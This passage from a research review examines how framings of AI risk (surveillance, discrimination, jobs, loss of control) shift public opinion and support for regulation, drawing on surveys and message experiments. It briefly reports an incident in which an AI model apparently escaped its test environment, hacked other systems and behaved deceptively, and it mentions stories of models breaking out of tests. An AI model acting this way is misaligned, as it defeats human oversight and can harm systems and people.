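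Discrimination by an AI system may also lead people to blame the humans behind it. *Blaming Humans and Machines* (2023), a study of reactions to harmful decisions by AI systems, reports that people blamed the developer and the user more when the system gave a discriminatory reason for its decision, but did not blame the system itself more.

These studies compare people's outrage at discrimination by a machine with their outrage at discrimination by a person. They show that a message about a biased manager would probably make people angrier than a similar message about biased AI, but they don't show that the AI message fails to worry people. The practical lesson for campaigners is to say which company built the system and what the company knew. A loss-of-control message might also provoke less outrage, because a story about an AI that resists shutdown also has no human villain. However, people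 can fear something without blaming anyone for it, as they do with earthquakes, so a lack of outrage may matter less for a warning about rogue AI.

### Does learning about bias reduce support for face recognition?

Information about bias makes people less favourable to face recognition. In February 2021, a researcher recruited 496 Americans through a website that pays for small tasks, aiming for about equal numbers of Democrats, Republicans and others. All read a neutral description of the technology. Just under half also read about studies showing that it makes more errors with racial minorities, which could harm people in those groups.

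| Average score | Description only | Description and bias message |
|---|---|---|
| Belief that face recognition increases inequality (1 to 7) | 4.42 | 4.95 |
| General acceptance of face recognition (1 to 5) | 2.94 | 2.49 |
| Acceptance in five particular situations (1 to 5) | 2.72 | 2.49 |

General acceptance fell by 0.45 points, a little over 0.4 standard deviations. This measure combined support with how risky, beneficial and worrying people found the technology, so it reflects concern as well as policy preferences. Acceptance of particular uses, such as police checks for security threats in public places or companies tracking attendance, fell by about half as much. People may be more willing to criticise face recognition in general than to give up a use that seems sensible to them.

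The researcher expected the message to have less effect on people who think some groups should dominate others, but found no clear evidence of this. The effect also didn't clearly depend on how authoritarian or individualistic people were. Karpa and Rochlitz, who cite the experiment, describe the fall in support as independent of political orientation. But with 496 participants, a difference in effect between groups is much harder to detect than a moderate overall effect, so conservatives and liberals may have reacted somewhat differently.

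The discrimination message may have worked partly because it was news to many people. Earlier research in four countries had found that respondents often mentioned surveillance and loss of privacy but rarely expected face recognition to increase discrimination. A surveillance message would have told them something they already believed. This makes it hard to rank the two messages by their effects, since the discrimination message could have a larger effect simply by being less familiar.

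More information doesn't always change opinions about policing. In another American experiment in 2021, showing people official figures on shootings by police in their cities did not change which police reforms they supported. Opinions about face recognition may have been easier to change because the political parties had not taken such firm positions on it.

Support for face recognition has also fallen outside experiments. Morning Consult's *Voter Support for Facial Recognition Technology Slips Amid Debates Over Its Use* reports that support fell from 49% of American voters in August 2018 to 42% the following June, and from 50% to 38% among African Americans. Before the August poll, the American Civil Liberties Union had published a test showing that a widely used system misidentified more than two dozen members of Congress, especially those from racial minorities, so the initial news of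 that test can't explain the later fall. Cities were also debating privacy and police powers between the two polls.

Black Americans are also harder to reassure. In Pew Research Center's 2021 survey, only about one in five Black adults thought face recognition would make policing fairer. Thirty-five percent of Black adults said police use would be more acceptable if people without criminal records could opt out of the databases, compared with 45% of White and 47% of Hispanic adults. Pew found the same pattern for the other two safeguards. People who already expect unfair treatment may not learn much from a message about bias, and may doubt that a rule would protect them.

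Opposition based on bias could also disappear if the technology becomes more accurate, but greater accuracy would not reassure people who object to the tracking of protesters. The bias experiment didn't separate these two objections, so it shows that a discrimination message can turn people against a surveillance technology, but not that it makes them more worried about surveillance.

### Why do security and civil-liberties messages have opposite effects?

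Most people want the state both to protect them and to leave them alone. A question about cameras or databases makes them weigh these two wishes, and a message can change their answer by bringing one wish to mind. A security message describes a threat that surveillance might stop, while a civil-liberties message describes what the people running the surveillance might do with their power.

The two messages also suggest different targets. People who read about terrorists are likely to imagine the state watching somebody else, but people who read about protesters may imagine it watching them or their friends. European research reviewed by Karpa and Rochlitz found more support for surveillance aimed at specific threats than for surveillance of everyone, and more support when a threat was on people's minds. The age gap in the United States also fits this explanation, if older Americans think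 of protesters as other people.

Security messages can raise support even where it is already high. *What determines public support for algorithmic governance solutions (AGS) in an autocracy?* reports a survey of 3,124 people in Kazakhstan in March 2025, where 78.1% approved of such systems to begin with. Presenting them as a solution to Islamic fundamentalism raised support further, as did presenting them as a solution to corruption. The corruption result suggests that a message can work without being about physical danger if it names a problem that people want the government to solve.

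Not every threat has this effect. The broken bench did not increase approval in any of Karpa and Rochlitz's five countries, though vandalism may be too mild a threat to frighten people. In Conrey and Haney's online sample, people who were more afraid of crime were not clearly more accepting of police surveillance after accounting for other differences. Conrey and Haney also cite a German study in which describing higher crime rates made no clear difference to acceptance. Fear of terrorism has the effect more consistently. After the attacks of September 2001, Americans became more willing to give up civil liberties for safety. Those who distrusted the government were less willing, which suggests that people have to believe those doing the surveillance will use their powers against the threat.

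A warning about loss of control could, like a warning about terrorism, make more monitoring seem necessary. To test this, researchers could show some participants a loss-of-control message and then ask all participants about a platform like the one Karpa and Rochlitz described. The questions would present the platform once as a way to find dangerous AI systems and once as a way to find protesters.

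## Which warnings about AI persuade people most, alone or combined?

When Americans compare short warnings about AI, they find those about jobs and children the most motivating and those about existential risk the least. Even so, articles about existential risk make readers see more danger and want more regulation. Warnings about rogue AI also seem to do better when they describe real events. None of the main message tests included a separate warning about surveillance, so it is unknown how one would rank.

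### How repeated choices become a score

Trippenbach and colleagues, of the Seismic Foundation, the agency Blue State and the Centre for Future Generations, tested 18 messages on 1,063 Americans on 20 and 21 October 2025 to find which would make people most likely to act, for instance by signing a petition or contacting a representative. They wrote three messages on each of six themes: children, existential risk, inequality, jobs, mental health and weapons of mass destruction. They used maximum difference scaling (MaxDiff), which calculates a score for each message from many small forced choices.

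1. A person sees four of the 18 messages, chosen at random, and picks the most and the least compelling.
2. Suppose the person picks A as the most compelling and D as the least. Those two answers settle five of the six possible pairings, because A beats B, C and D, while B and C both beat D. Only the order of B and C remains unknown.
3. Each person answers 15 of these questions and so sees each message about three times. With 1,063 people, that makes 15,945 questions, and each message appears about 3,500 times.
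4. In the simplest kind of scoring, the researcher takes the number of times people picked a message as best, subtracts the number of times they picked it as worst, and divides by the number of times it appeared. A message that appeared 3,500 times, with 1,200 best picks and 500 worst picks, would score (1,200 − 500) ÷ 3,500, or 0.2.

Trippenbach and colleagues may have used a more complex formula, but they read their scores the same way. A score of zero means that people picked a message as best about as often as they picked it as worst.

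Every question produces one best and one worst message, so the scores balance around zero. Some messages must therefore score below zero even if all 18 are persuasive. Like any forced-choice question, MaxDiff can't show how persuasive the last-place message is on its own.

It also has no control group. Everyone sees messages on all the themes, and nobody reports their opinions before and after seeing them. A person who picks a message about jobs as the most compelling may have been worried about jobs for years, in which case the message matched an existing opinion rather than changing it.

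### Jobs and children first, extinction last

Messages about jobs had the highest average score, followed by those about children. Messages about weapons of mass destruction did moderately well. People were more likely to pick messages about inequality, mental health and existential risk as the least persuasive, and existential risk came last overall. It was the worst or second-worst theme in most demographic groups, and even among 18- to 24-year-olds it ranked fourth of six.

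Three messages are not many to represent a theme. One mental health message, in which someone says that AI was a good therapist until it made them doubt what was real, did so badly that it lowered the whole theme's average, which would otherwise have been about zero. Poor wording could have lowered the average for existential risk in the same way, although Trippenbach and colleagues kept the messages similar in length and found that theme mattered more than style.

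The ranking is quite different from what people say when asked about each danger separately. In an earlier survey of about 10,000 people in five countries, the Seismic Foundation found that 57% were concerned about AI's effect on jobs and 60% about its effect on relationships. Trippenbach and colleagues note that around 60% of people in various polls are concerned about losing control of AI. These figures come from different surveys, and loss of control is not the same as extinction, but small differences in concern can produce a clear ranking when people have to choose.

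Messages about surveillance might not have scored well, even though surveillance already happens and is easy to picture. Inequality is also a present harm, and it did poorly. Adding surveillance messages could also have changed the scores of all 18 messages tested, by taking votes from other themes.

### A smaller gap in Britain

In a British test, a warning about loss of control scored much closer to the others. For the *UK AI Compass*, a study by the research consultancy Diffusion, YouGov surveyed 2,911 adults in November and December 2025. Participants listened to five recorded messages in random order and moved a slider between 0 and 100 to show how persuasive they found each one as it played. After each recording, they gave it a second, more considered rating.

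| Message | What it asks for | Considered rating |
|---|---|---|
| Copyright | Consent and payment when AI companies use people's work | 75.4 |
| Independent regulator | Legal powers to test, audit and switch off unsafe systems | 72.7 |
| Workers | A seat at the table for workers and unions | 72.2 |
| Long-term risk | Safeguards now, to keep AI under human control | 70.4 |
| Innovation and growth | Flexible rules that support business | 67.1 |

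The message about human control came fourth, but only five points behind the top message. In a MaxDiff test, even a gap this small could have produced a clear loser. The second-placed message also includes a call for the power to switch off unsafe systems, one of the remedies that follow from the loss-of-control framing. People may like this remedy more than the warning that usually comes with it.

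The long-term message did worse while people were listening. Ten seconds in, it scored 53.9, while the other four all scored above 61. Diffusion concludes that the message fails to move people in the moment, but the slider scores are hard to interpret. When scores dropped during a passage about corporations replacing British workers, Diffusion concluded that listeners disliked the prospect, not the message. The long-term message's low scores could just as well reflect dislike of the prospect of runaway AI. The considered ratings are safer evidence because people gave them after hearing the whole argument.

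Participants in Diffusion's focus groups were harsher. One called the loss-of-control message "scaremongering" and compared it to the panic before the year 2000. Another said people could simply pull the plug. The groups met in April 2026, before that summer's stories about AI models breaking out of tests. They might have answered differently a few months later.

### Why would extinction come last?

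Trippenbach and colleagues offer three psychological explanations, all drawn from research on other subjects. They acknowledge having no direct experimental evidence that any of the three applies to warnings about AI, but their own results and the British survey allow a rough check.

The first explanation is that people avoid thinking about their own deaths. According to terror management theory, a reminder of death makes people defensive, so they cling to their existing beliefs and dismiss the message. If this were the main problem, messages about weapons of mass destruction should have done about as badly as messages about extinction, but they did better. Trippenbach and colleagues suspect, perhaps rightly, that worries about world security raised the score for weapons. But a reminder of death clearly doesn't always make a message fail, because the theme of children was stronger still,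 and focus groups discussing it kept returning to teenagers who had killed themselves after talking to chatbots.

People also underestimate exponential growth. Something that doubles every year grows about a thousandfold in ten years, but most people guess far less. A forecast that AI will soon improve itself rapidly may therefore sound absurd. The message test can't check this, because it didn't include existential messages that differ only in whether they depend on rapid growth. The British participant who wanted to pull out the plug had a different objection, that even a very capable machine would be easy to stop.

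The third explanation is the self-reference effect, the tendency to remember and engage with information that relates to oneself. It only loosely fits the success of messages about jobs and children. The people who responded most strongly to both themes were 65 or older, and most people that age have retired. Messages about children also ranked second among people without children. In Britain, Diffusion found that 38% of parents with children under 18 were concerned about AI as a threat to children, compared with 41% of other adults. People seem to respond to harm they can imagine happening to somebody, whether or not it could happen to them.

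A simpler explanation is that many people don't believe AI will wipe out humanity. Zhang and Dafoe's respondents in 2018 gave a catastrophe low importance when they thought it unlikely. Weapons of mass destruction are easier to believe in because they already exist. If disbelief is the obstacle, evidence that AI systems can escape human control should help the loss-of-control framing more than softer language about death would.

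### What frightening and hopeful articles change

In a master's dissertation at the University of Oxford, Roniger tested whether warnings about existential risk change opinions by randomly assigning 1,200 Americans to four groups. One was a control group, and the other three each read a different version of an article about how advanced AI could cause a catastrophe, either because bad actors misuse it or because it gets out of control. The fear version focused on the risks, the hope version stressed promising efforts to reduce them, and the mixed version moved from fear to hope.

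| Outcome | Result |
|---|---|
| Perceived existential risk | Highest after the fear article, then the mixed one, then the hope one |
| Support for a federal agency to regulate AI | Higher than in the control group after all three, with no clear difference between them |
| Support for a six-month pause in some AI development | The fear article had the strongest effect |
| Intention to read or talk about AI risks | Slightly higher after the fear and hope articles |

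In the control group, 2% of people called the risk "extremely high", compared with 9% of those who read the fear article. If the groups were equal in size, that is about six people versus about 27. The fear article also cut the share who called the risk "extremely low" to a third of the control group's.

Readers of the most frightening article took the danger more seriously, which makes it hard to accept that people simply shut out reminders of their own extinction. They also found that article less credible, which partly offset the effect of fear. Average support for regulation was highest among readers of the hope article, though not by a clear margin. Roniger attributes this to readers finding the article more believable and being more confident that regulation would work.

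The evidence that readers' feelings explain the results is weaker than the evidence from comparing the articles. Roniger assigned the articles at random but could only measure the fear and hope that people reported afterwards. Readers who felt more afraid also wanted a pause more, but they may already have been more worried about AI. Each emotion also had only one article, so some other difference between the texts could have caused the results. Roniger calls the work highly imperfect, partly because it tested many things without firm hypotheses, and is reluctant to base recommendations on it alone.

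Still, the experiment shows how a message could come last in the MaxDiff test and yet persuade people. An American could find a message about extinction less compelling than one about jobs, but support regulation more after reading it than after reading nothing. All three articles combined misuse with loss of control, so the experiment can't show which of the two persuaded people. It also didn't measure concern about present harms. The headline experiments by Hoes and Gilardi, which found no consistent distraction from them, are better evidence on that question.

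### From opinions to petitions

Messages that people call motivating don't necessarily get them to do anything. *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* (Battiston, Boffa and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence on this, from a survey of 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy in October and November 2024. Participants read one of three invented statements by a politician, or none. The politician either promised higher productivity and new jobs from automation and AI (optimistic), predicted fewer jobs and worse conditions and promised to protect workers (pessimistic), or called the future uncertain and promised both the economic gains and the protection (balanced). Participants had to answer questions about what they had read before they could continue.

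Participants then said whether politicians should intervene on AI and automation. Next, they could choose one of three Change.org petitions, each matching one of the three statements, or decline to sign any.

| Statement | Wants politicians to intervene | Willing to sign a petition |
|---|---|---|
| None | 64% | 45% |
| Optimistic | 2.6 points lower | 3.0 points lower |
| Balanced | 4.0 points higher | 3.5 points lower |
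| Pessimistic | 6.7 points higher | No clear change |

The pessimistic statement is a warning about jobs, the theme that scored highest in the MaxDiff test. It made people want more intervention but did not clearly make them more willing to sign anything. A politician's three paragraphs are different from a campaigner's single line, and Europeans may react differently from Americans, but the result is a reason not to assume that a theme with a high MaxDiff score will lead people to act. In focus groups, Trippenbach and colleagues similarly noticed that people cared a great deal about jobs but rarely saw losing one as a political matter, often thinking it was up to them to retrain.

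About 43% of the whole sample chose a petition they said they would sign, but only around 3% signed one on the website. The polling company allowed the link only at the end of the survey, which probably reduced the number of signatures. Of those who signed, 52% chose the balanced petition, 36% the pessimistic one and 12% the optimistic one. Battiston and colleagues could not match the signatures to the statements people had read, so all their results about the statements concern willingness to sign. Answers in the MaxDiff test about which message would make someone contact a representative are even further removed from behaviour.

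Internet searches are another sign of what moves people. Trippenbach and colleagues note that searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero through the extinction statement and the British summit of 2023, then rose in August 2025 amid news of a teenager's suicide after conversations with a chatbot. This suggests that a real death can draw attention to regulation that expert warnings did not. They acknowledge, though, that searches follow the news and don't predict lasting commitment.

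In the petition experiment, the pessimistic statement made people more likely to mention job losses as a reason for intervention, mostly among those who had been optimistic about AI. In the control group, 66% already expected AI to reduce the number of jobs, so a warning about jobs may feel compelling to many people but change few minds. The same could be true of surveillance, which also worries most people already, whereas more people remain to be convinced about loss of control.

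Battiston and colleagues questioned 2,991 of the participants again about two months later and no longer found a difference between the groups in demand for intervention. With around 750 people in each group, the margin of error for a comparison is about five points, so part of the original 6.7-point effect could have remained undetected. Donald Trump had also been elected and the German government had fallen in the meantime.

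### Does one warning prepare people for another?

The balanced statement and Roniger's mixed article both combine a danger with something reassuring. The balanced statement's effect on demand for intervention fell between the effects of the two texts it combined, as did the mixed article's effect on perceived risk. Neither result shows what happens when a message combines two dangers.

Engagious tested such a combination in focus groups in July and August 2026. It played a script to groups of conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women, who turned a dial to rate it as they listened. The version that worked best had four stages.

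1. It began with present harms: lost jobs, data centres, harm to children, dehumanisation and loss of privacy.
2. It then described the Hugging Face incident, in which an OpenAI model escaped its test environment, hacked other systems and behaved deceptively.
3. Future dangers came next. People might use AI to cause a catastrophe or to gain control over others, or AI might threaten humans by itself.
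4. It ended with six proposed policies, such as a "kill switch" and compulsory reports of worrying incidents.

Engagious expected that people would listen to a warning about catastrophe only after hearing their existing worries acknowledged. In the first round, acknowledging those worries wasn't enough. The script supported its claims about the future with warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run AI companies. Liberals found these fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. In the second round, the script instead told the story of the incident, which most people had never heard of. Many were horrified, and people took the future dangers much more seriously.

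That fits the idea that disbelief holds back the loss-of-control framing. But Engagious changed several things between the rounds. In the new script, it acknowledged that the danger sounded like science fiction and Hollywood, which may have made sceptics more receptive. It also dropped a claim that AI makes people dumber, which AI users had not believed about themselves, and said that AI is dehumanising, which listeners received much better. Removing a claim that listeners thought was false may have made them trust the rest of the script more. The second round also took place a few weeks later, when there was more news about AI, and any difference between the people in the two rounds would also have affected the results.

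There is even less evidence that the order mattered, because both rounds began with present harms. Engagious didn't test a script that opened with the incident or one that left out jobs and privacy, so the story might have worked just as well without any preparation. People in a focus group also hear each other's reactions, and one horrified person can sway the others, so a group of eight doesn't provide eight independent opinions.

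A survey experiment could separate these effects by giving different people different parts of the script. The invented figures below show average worry about loss of control in such an experiment, on a scale from 0 to 10.

| What people read | Worry about loss of control |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 5.0 |
| Privacy warning | 5.2 |
| Account of the incident | 5.9 |
| Privacy warning, then the incident | 6.6 |

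Here the privacy warning adds 0.2 and the incident adds 0.9, so people who read both would average 6.1 if the effects simply added up. They average 6.6, which is 0.5 more than that. An average of 5.7 would mean that the warnings weakened each other. Adding a fifth group that reads about the incident first would show whether order matters, and asking about worry over surveillance would show whether the incident also strengthens the effect of the privacy warning.

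The Engagious script mentions privacy, people who use AI to gain control over others, and AI that acts by itself, so it contains both of the dangers that such an experiment would need. Listeners did not reject it as confusing, which at least shows that a message can include all three. The groups supported the six policies even in the first round, whether or not they worried about catastrophe, so the incident may have made the danger more believable without being necessary to win support for the policies.

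### A common villain

Blaming the same people for different dangers could also make warnings more persuasive. Diffusion asked Britons whether they would rather "rein in the unchecked power of billionaires" and wealthy corporations that use technologies such as AI, or support the businesses, engineers and scientists behind these innovations. They preferred the first by 63.5% to 27.1%.

| Party people intend to vote for | Restrain billionaires | Back business | Unsure |
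|---|---|---|---|
| Conservative | 47% | 49% | 4% |
| Reform UK | 55% | 34% | 11% |
| Labour | 62% | 31% | 7% |
| Green | 90% | 6% | 4% |

The theme's support from both the Greens and Reform UK, a right-wing populist party, is striking, and is why Diffusion recommends it to campaigners. But every respondent was given a choice that mentioned billionaires, so the result doesn't show that blaming them increases support for regulating AI. To test that, Diffusion would have needed to give some people the same choice without mentioning billionaires. Many respondents may just dislike billionaires, whatever they do with AI.

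Diffusion tested two versions of the argument, and neither had a general advantage. In one, billionaires use AI to increase their fortunes at the expense of jobs and wages. In the other, they use it to take over and control too much of people's lives and the country. Diffusion reports that the takeover version does slightly better with the most populist groups, but its figures for the group it calls Alarmed Populists show the opposite, with 91% choosing the wealth version and 85% the takeover version. The takeover version did better among Market Optimists, the group most favourable to AI companies, by 42% to 31%.

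The takeover version is the British study's closest match to a surveillance message, because it describes powerful people using a working technology to control others. The study mentions monitoring explicitly only in a question about a national digital identity system. 51% opposed the system on the grounds that it would let officials and companies track people, while 35% favoured making it easier to prove one's identity online.

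Diffusion did randomise one description of who is responsible, in a question asking three groups how important it is for the United Kingdom to develop its own AI. With no added wording, 53% answered "extremely" or "very" important. Adding "rather than relying on technologies from the United States" raised this to 63%, while adding "before China does" gave 55%. With about 900 people in each group, the ten-point rise is too large to be due to chance. The results by party are much less reliable. Diffusion emphasises a 20-point rise among people who voted Green in 2024, but each group probably included fewer than 60 of them. A chart of the same answers also labels the question as one about strong laws to regulate AI, but someone could easily support developing AI in the United Kingdom without supporting strong laws, or the reverse.

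From these results, Diffusion concludes that a good message names who is responsible, describes a concrete harm and offers a remedy, and that campaigners should never present AI itself as the actor. Five messages are too few to establish this, since the copyright message may have won just because people care about artists. The advice would also be easier to follow for surveillance, which always has a watcher, than for loss of control, where the danger is that nobody is in charge. A campaigner could still say that a company released a system it could not stop. The account of the Hugging Face incident already has a named company, a harm that took place and an obvious remedy, so it may have succeeded with the focus groups partly because of these features, and not only because it is true.

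## Do different framings lead people to support different regulations?

Warnings about AI tend to raise support for regulating it, usually by a small amount. It is much less clear that warnings about surveillance mainly raise support for limits on surveillance, or that warnings about rogue AI mainly raise support for rules on advanced systems, because researchers tend to ask about regulation in general or about one policy at a time. The best evidence that a message raises support most for the policy that matches it comes from an experiment about AI and energy use.

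### Which rules fit which framing?

| Framing | Rules that fit it | Whom they restrain | Effect on the other dangers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surveillance | Bans on live face recognition, consent before collecting personal data, limits on how much data companies keep | Police, governments, employers and companies that watch people | Would end some biased uses of face recognition, but would not stop a rogue system |
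| Discrimination | Yearly bias checks, published audits of training data | Companies that build or use AI to make decisions about people | Could make face recognition more accurate without making it rarer |
| Loss of control | Tests before release, incident reports, a pause, a ban on AI smarter than humans | Developers of the most advanced systems | A pause might delay new surveillance tools, but would leave existing cameras in place |

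Some of these rules are already law. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025) notes that the European Union's AI Act strictly limits real-time biometric surveillance and some American local governments ban their police from using face recognition.

People don't always keep to these pairings. In the 2021 experiment, a message about racial bias made people less willing to accept face recognition, a surveillance technology. Someone who worries about discrimination might also want a pause that lasts until companies have shown that their systems are fair.

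To find out whether a framing raises support more for rules that address the danger it describes than for other rules, researchers need at least two messages, a control group and questions about at least two policies. Suppose a surveillance message raises support for limits on face recognition by eight points and support for testing advanced AI by two. If a loss-of-control message has the opposite pattern, the framings are leading people to support different regulations. If each message raises support for both policies by five points, the messages are increasing support for AI regulation in general, and it matters little which danger people heard about.

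### Articles about benefits and risks

In May 2024, researchers surveyed about 3,000 Americans. All of them read a one-sentence definition of AI, and a control group read nothing else. The others also read a mock news article of just over 400 words about either AI's benefits or its risks. The two articles covered the same subjects, including jobs, health care, education and public safety. The benefits article praised face recognition for making people safer, while the risks article warned of personal surveillance. The risks article also warned of serious errors, unfeeling robots and students who never learn to write.

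The table shows how each article changed the average answer, compared with the control group, on scales from 1 to 7.

| Opinion | Benefits article | Risks article |
|---|---|---|
| AI will have good effects on jobs, health care, safety, education and quality of life | +0.40 | −0.80 |
| Support for developing AI further | +0.24 | −0.67 |
| Importance of federal regulation | No clear change | +0.21 |
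| Scientists should understand all the problems before releasing more AI | No clear change | +0.31 |

The risks article reduced readers' support for AI development more than three times as much as it raised the importance they gave to federal regulation. Some readers may have come to dislike AI without wanting the federal government to take charge of it, and others may have already thought regulation very important.

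The last row is the most interesting for comparing framings, because a demand to understand the problems before release is close to the testing rules that go with loss of control. The article that strengthened this demand described the risks of developing AI further, in areas such as jobs, education and public safety. Because it combined several warnings, we can't tell which of them made people more cautious, or how much the passage on surveillance contributed. The researchers also didn't ask about limits on data or face recognition, so we don't know whether support for those rules would have grown more.

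The comparison with the control group is flawed because the researchers removed anyone who spent less than 30 seconds on an article, and the control group had no article to read. The control group ended up with 1,330 people, and the article groups with 829 and 877. If the remaining readers were already more interested in AI, or more worried about it, they would have differed from the control group before they read anything. The comparison between the two articles is more reliable because the same rule applied to both groups.

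### Does a message help the policy that fits it?

Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025), in *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, asked 2,142 Americans about two quite different policies. Some participants were given a short text on how AI can save energy, others were given a text on how much energy it uses, and a control group was given neither. Half the texts came from a scientist and half from a news outlet, but the source made little difference. All answers below are on scales from −100 to 100.

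| Outcome | Positive message | Negative message |
|---|---|---|
| Belief that AI will be good for the environment | +20.5 | −29.4 |
| Support for subsidies for AI-controlled heating and cooling | +15.4 | −6.3 |
| Support for stricter environmental regulation of AI companies | −4.2 | +5.4 |

The positive message raised support for the subsidy nearly four times as much as it lowered support for regulation. Brodeur and colleagues suggest this is because the message and the subsidy were both about saving energy in buildings. If they are right, a message raises support most for a policy that deals with the subject it describes, so a campaign to limit police cameras would be more effective if its message were about those cameras.

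The negative message fits this explanation less well. It described the energy that AI consumes, and stricter environmental rules for AI companies are an obvious remedy, yet support for them rose by only 5.4 points. Perhaps people had firmer opinions about regulation than about smart heating, which few had probably thought about. A subsidy also offers people something, so they may be more willing to support it.

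According to the abstract, positive messages lowered support for regulation, but the evidence for this is weak. Support fell by 4.2 points, with a P value of 0.069 in a one-sided test, which counts only effects in the direction the researchers predicted. A two-sided test would double the P value to about 0.14. The fall was clear only when the text came from a news outlet (6.0 points, one-sided P = 0.034). The evidence that negative messages raised support is stronger (one-sided P = 0.027), though the result would narrowly miss the usual 0.05 threshold in a two-sided test.

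Reading about energy use also made people 10.5 points more pessimistic about what AI will do to humanity, while people who read about efficient buildings became more willing to pay for a chatbot. Brodeur and colleagues think people may put different technologies in a single category called "AI". If so, a warning about face recognition might lead them to support rules for all AI, including advanced models. That would help both campaigns but make it hard for either to direct public support towards its own law.

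*Framing the Social Implications of AI* (FrameWorks Institute, 2026) collected data that could show whether messages about discrimination increase support for some rules more than others. In three experiments between July 2022 and March 2023, the institute showed 7,867 American adults dozens of short messages about biased AI, then asked about policies that included limits on the personal data companies may hold, yearly bias evaluations and independent audits. One pair of messages resembled the surveillance framing because it said that companies often collect people's data without their knowledge or consent.

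The graphs that FrameWorks Institute published show effects on people's understanding of AI but don't include results for policy support. For example, agreement that biased generative AI (AI that produces text and images) causes harm was 6.5% higher among people who read that AI "echoes" the interests of the powerful. FrameWorks advises campaigners and would have good reason to publicise a rise in policy support, so the missing results weakly suggest that it didn't find one. The researchers also averaged each person's answers about all the policies into one score, which would hide whether a message mainly raised support for the policies that matched it. A message that raised support for bias checks and did nothing for data limits would get the same result as one that raised support for both by half as much.

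In one published result, messages about the people who design, test and use AI made readers less likely to think that AI can function without humans, by about 4% in one version and 6% in another, though one of these results was marginal. FrameWorks Institute regards this as correcting a misconception. But someone who has just learned that AI can't work without people may find it harder to believe that a system could escape human control. A campaign against bias could therefore weaken support for rules on rogue AI without making anyone less worried about AI as a whole. To test this, researchers would need to show people these messages and then ask them about a pause or an off switch.

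### Do more frightened people want stronger rules?

Bullock and colleagues studied the link between fear and support for regulation in a survey of 1,099 American adults from May to July 2023. They distinguished softer rules, which slow AI development, from stronger ones, which ban AI smarter than humans, data centres large enough to train such AI, and AI with feelings or awareness. Average support was almost the same for both, at 4.8 and 4.7 on a scale from 1 to 7.

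The table shows how well each attitude predicted support when Bullock and colleagues compared people who were alike in the other attitudes and in traits such as age and income. A figure of 0.5 means people one standard deviation higher on the attitude were half a standard deviation higher in support.

| Attitude | Slowing AI down | Banning advanced AI |
|---|---|---|
| Sees AI as a risk | 0.49 | 0.59 |
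| Trusts government to regulate AI | 0.16 | 0.12 |
| Trusts AI companies | −0.14 | No clear link |
| Trusts AI technology | −0.18 | −0.16 |

Perceived risk was by far the best predictor of support for both. But Bullock and colleagues asked how much danger people saw and little about what kind. Respondents said whether they thought AI was likely to cause extinction and whether it might harm them personally, other Americans or future generations. None of the statements mentioned surveillance, but someone who feared a police state could agree with most of them.

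Such figures can depend on which other factors are controlled for. Trust in government, by itself, had almost no correlation with support for slowing AI down (−0.05) or banning it (−0.01). The positive link in the table appears only after controlling for trust in companies and technology, because people who trust one of the three tend to trust the others. People who fear government surveillance presumably trust the government less than most, so they might be less keen to let it regulate advanced AI than equally worried people who trust it more.

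None of this shows a framing effect, because these respondents read no message. A general distrust of technology could explain both their fear and their support for a ban, and some may have already favoured a ban and so agreed with anything that made AI sound dangerous. Even if fear causes all of the extra support, a message must first make people more afraid. One that raised perceived risk by a fifth of a standard deviation, for instance, would raise support for slowing AI down by only about a tenth.

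In a German survey, fear that AI would become uncontrollable was closely related to finding the European Union's planned rules too weak, but barely related to thinking there should be legal requirements for AI at all. *Understanding support for AI regulation* (Cremaschi, Lee and Leonelli, 2025) used June 2023 telephone interviews with 1,506 people to build a Bayesian network, a diagram of which answers help to predict which others. In the network, people with this fear were more likely to find the rules too weak, and people who found them too weak were in turn more likely to think there should be legal requirements.

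| "I fear AI will become uncontrollable" | Says EU rules are not strict enough | Wants legal requirements for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Strongly agrees | 48% | About 91% |
| Strongly disagrees | 17% | About 88% |

The middle column comes from Cremaschi and colleagues, and the last column is a rough calculation from their other figures. Support for legal requirements was 93% among people who found the EU rules too weak, 92% among those who found them appropriate, 73% among those who found them too strict and 88% among those who didn't know. Weighting these figures by the share of people in each row who held each view gives 91% and 88%. The gap between the rows is therefore 31 points on one question about regulation but only about three on another.

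Some of these Germans explained in their own words why they saw AI as a risk. The interviewers' organisation sorted the answers into types, which Cremaschi and colleagues grouped into themes. One theme was the loss of control, autonomy or freedom, and another combined privacy, surveillance and misinformation. Knowing which of these themes a person had mentioned barely helped to predict whether they wanted legal requirements. This is the closest these studies come to comparing the two fears. It suggests that people with either fear want AI regulated, but doesn't show that they want the same regulations. Cremaschi and colleagues also warn that a single survey can't establish causation, so the arrows in a network don't necessarily represent causes.

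### When nearly everyone already says yes

About 90% of the German respondents wanted legal requirements for AI, which leaves little room for any message to raise support. This ceiling effect can hide a successful message. If a message won over a fifth of the people who didn't yet support the requirements, total support would rise by only about 2 percentage points.

- If 50% support the policy without the message, 60% support it with the message. An experiment with 1,000 people in each group has a margin of error of about four points for the difference, so it would easily detect the gain of ten.
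- If 90% support the policy without the message, 92% support it with the message. The margin of error is now about 2.5 points, so the same experiment would probably report no clear effect.

The message is equally persuasive in both cases. In practice the second is likely to be even worse, because the last tenth of the population may be mostly people who oppose regulation on principle.

Many of the policies associated with loss of control start out nearly as popular. Quinnipiac found 86% support for independent safety standards. *Ensuring the Consent of the Governed* (Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle, 2026), a study by the research organisation RAND, asked 2,000 American adults in March and April 2025 to rate how important it is to monitor and oversee AI systems that match or exceed human abilities. 78% chose 6 or more out of 10, and 48% chose 10, so a frightening article could not have raised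 the ratings of nearly half the respondents. The focus groups that heard the dial-test script also backed its policies whether or not they feared a catastrophe.

AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026), which surveyed 2,140 adults from 24 to 28 September, has the same problem. About eight in ten adults wanted the government to give priority to human control of AI, and about as many wanted it to give priority to protecting workers. Similar shares of Democrats and Republicans gave high priority to these two goals and to promoting innovation, which can conflict with both.

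Researchers are more likely to find framing effects on questions where support is lower or more divided. AP-NORC found that 64% of respondents thought AI was developing too quickly, including 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans, so a message could change more minds about speed than about human control. The parties also disagreed about how much priority to give environmental harm and competition with other countries. The pollsters' summary of government priorities does not mention surveillance.

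### Making people choose between policies

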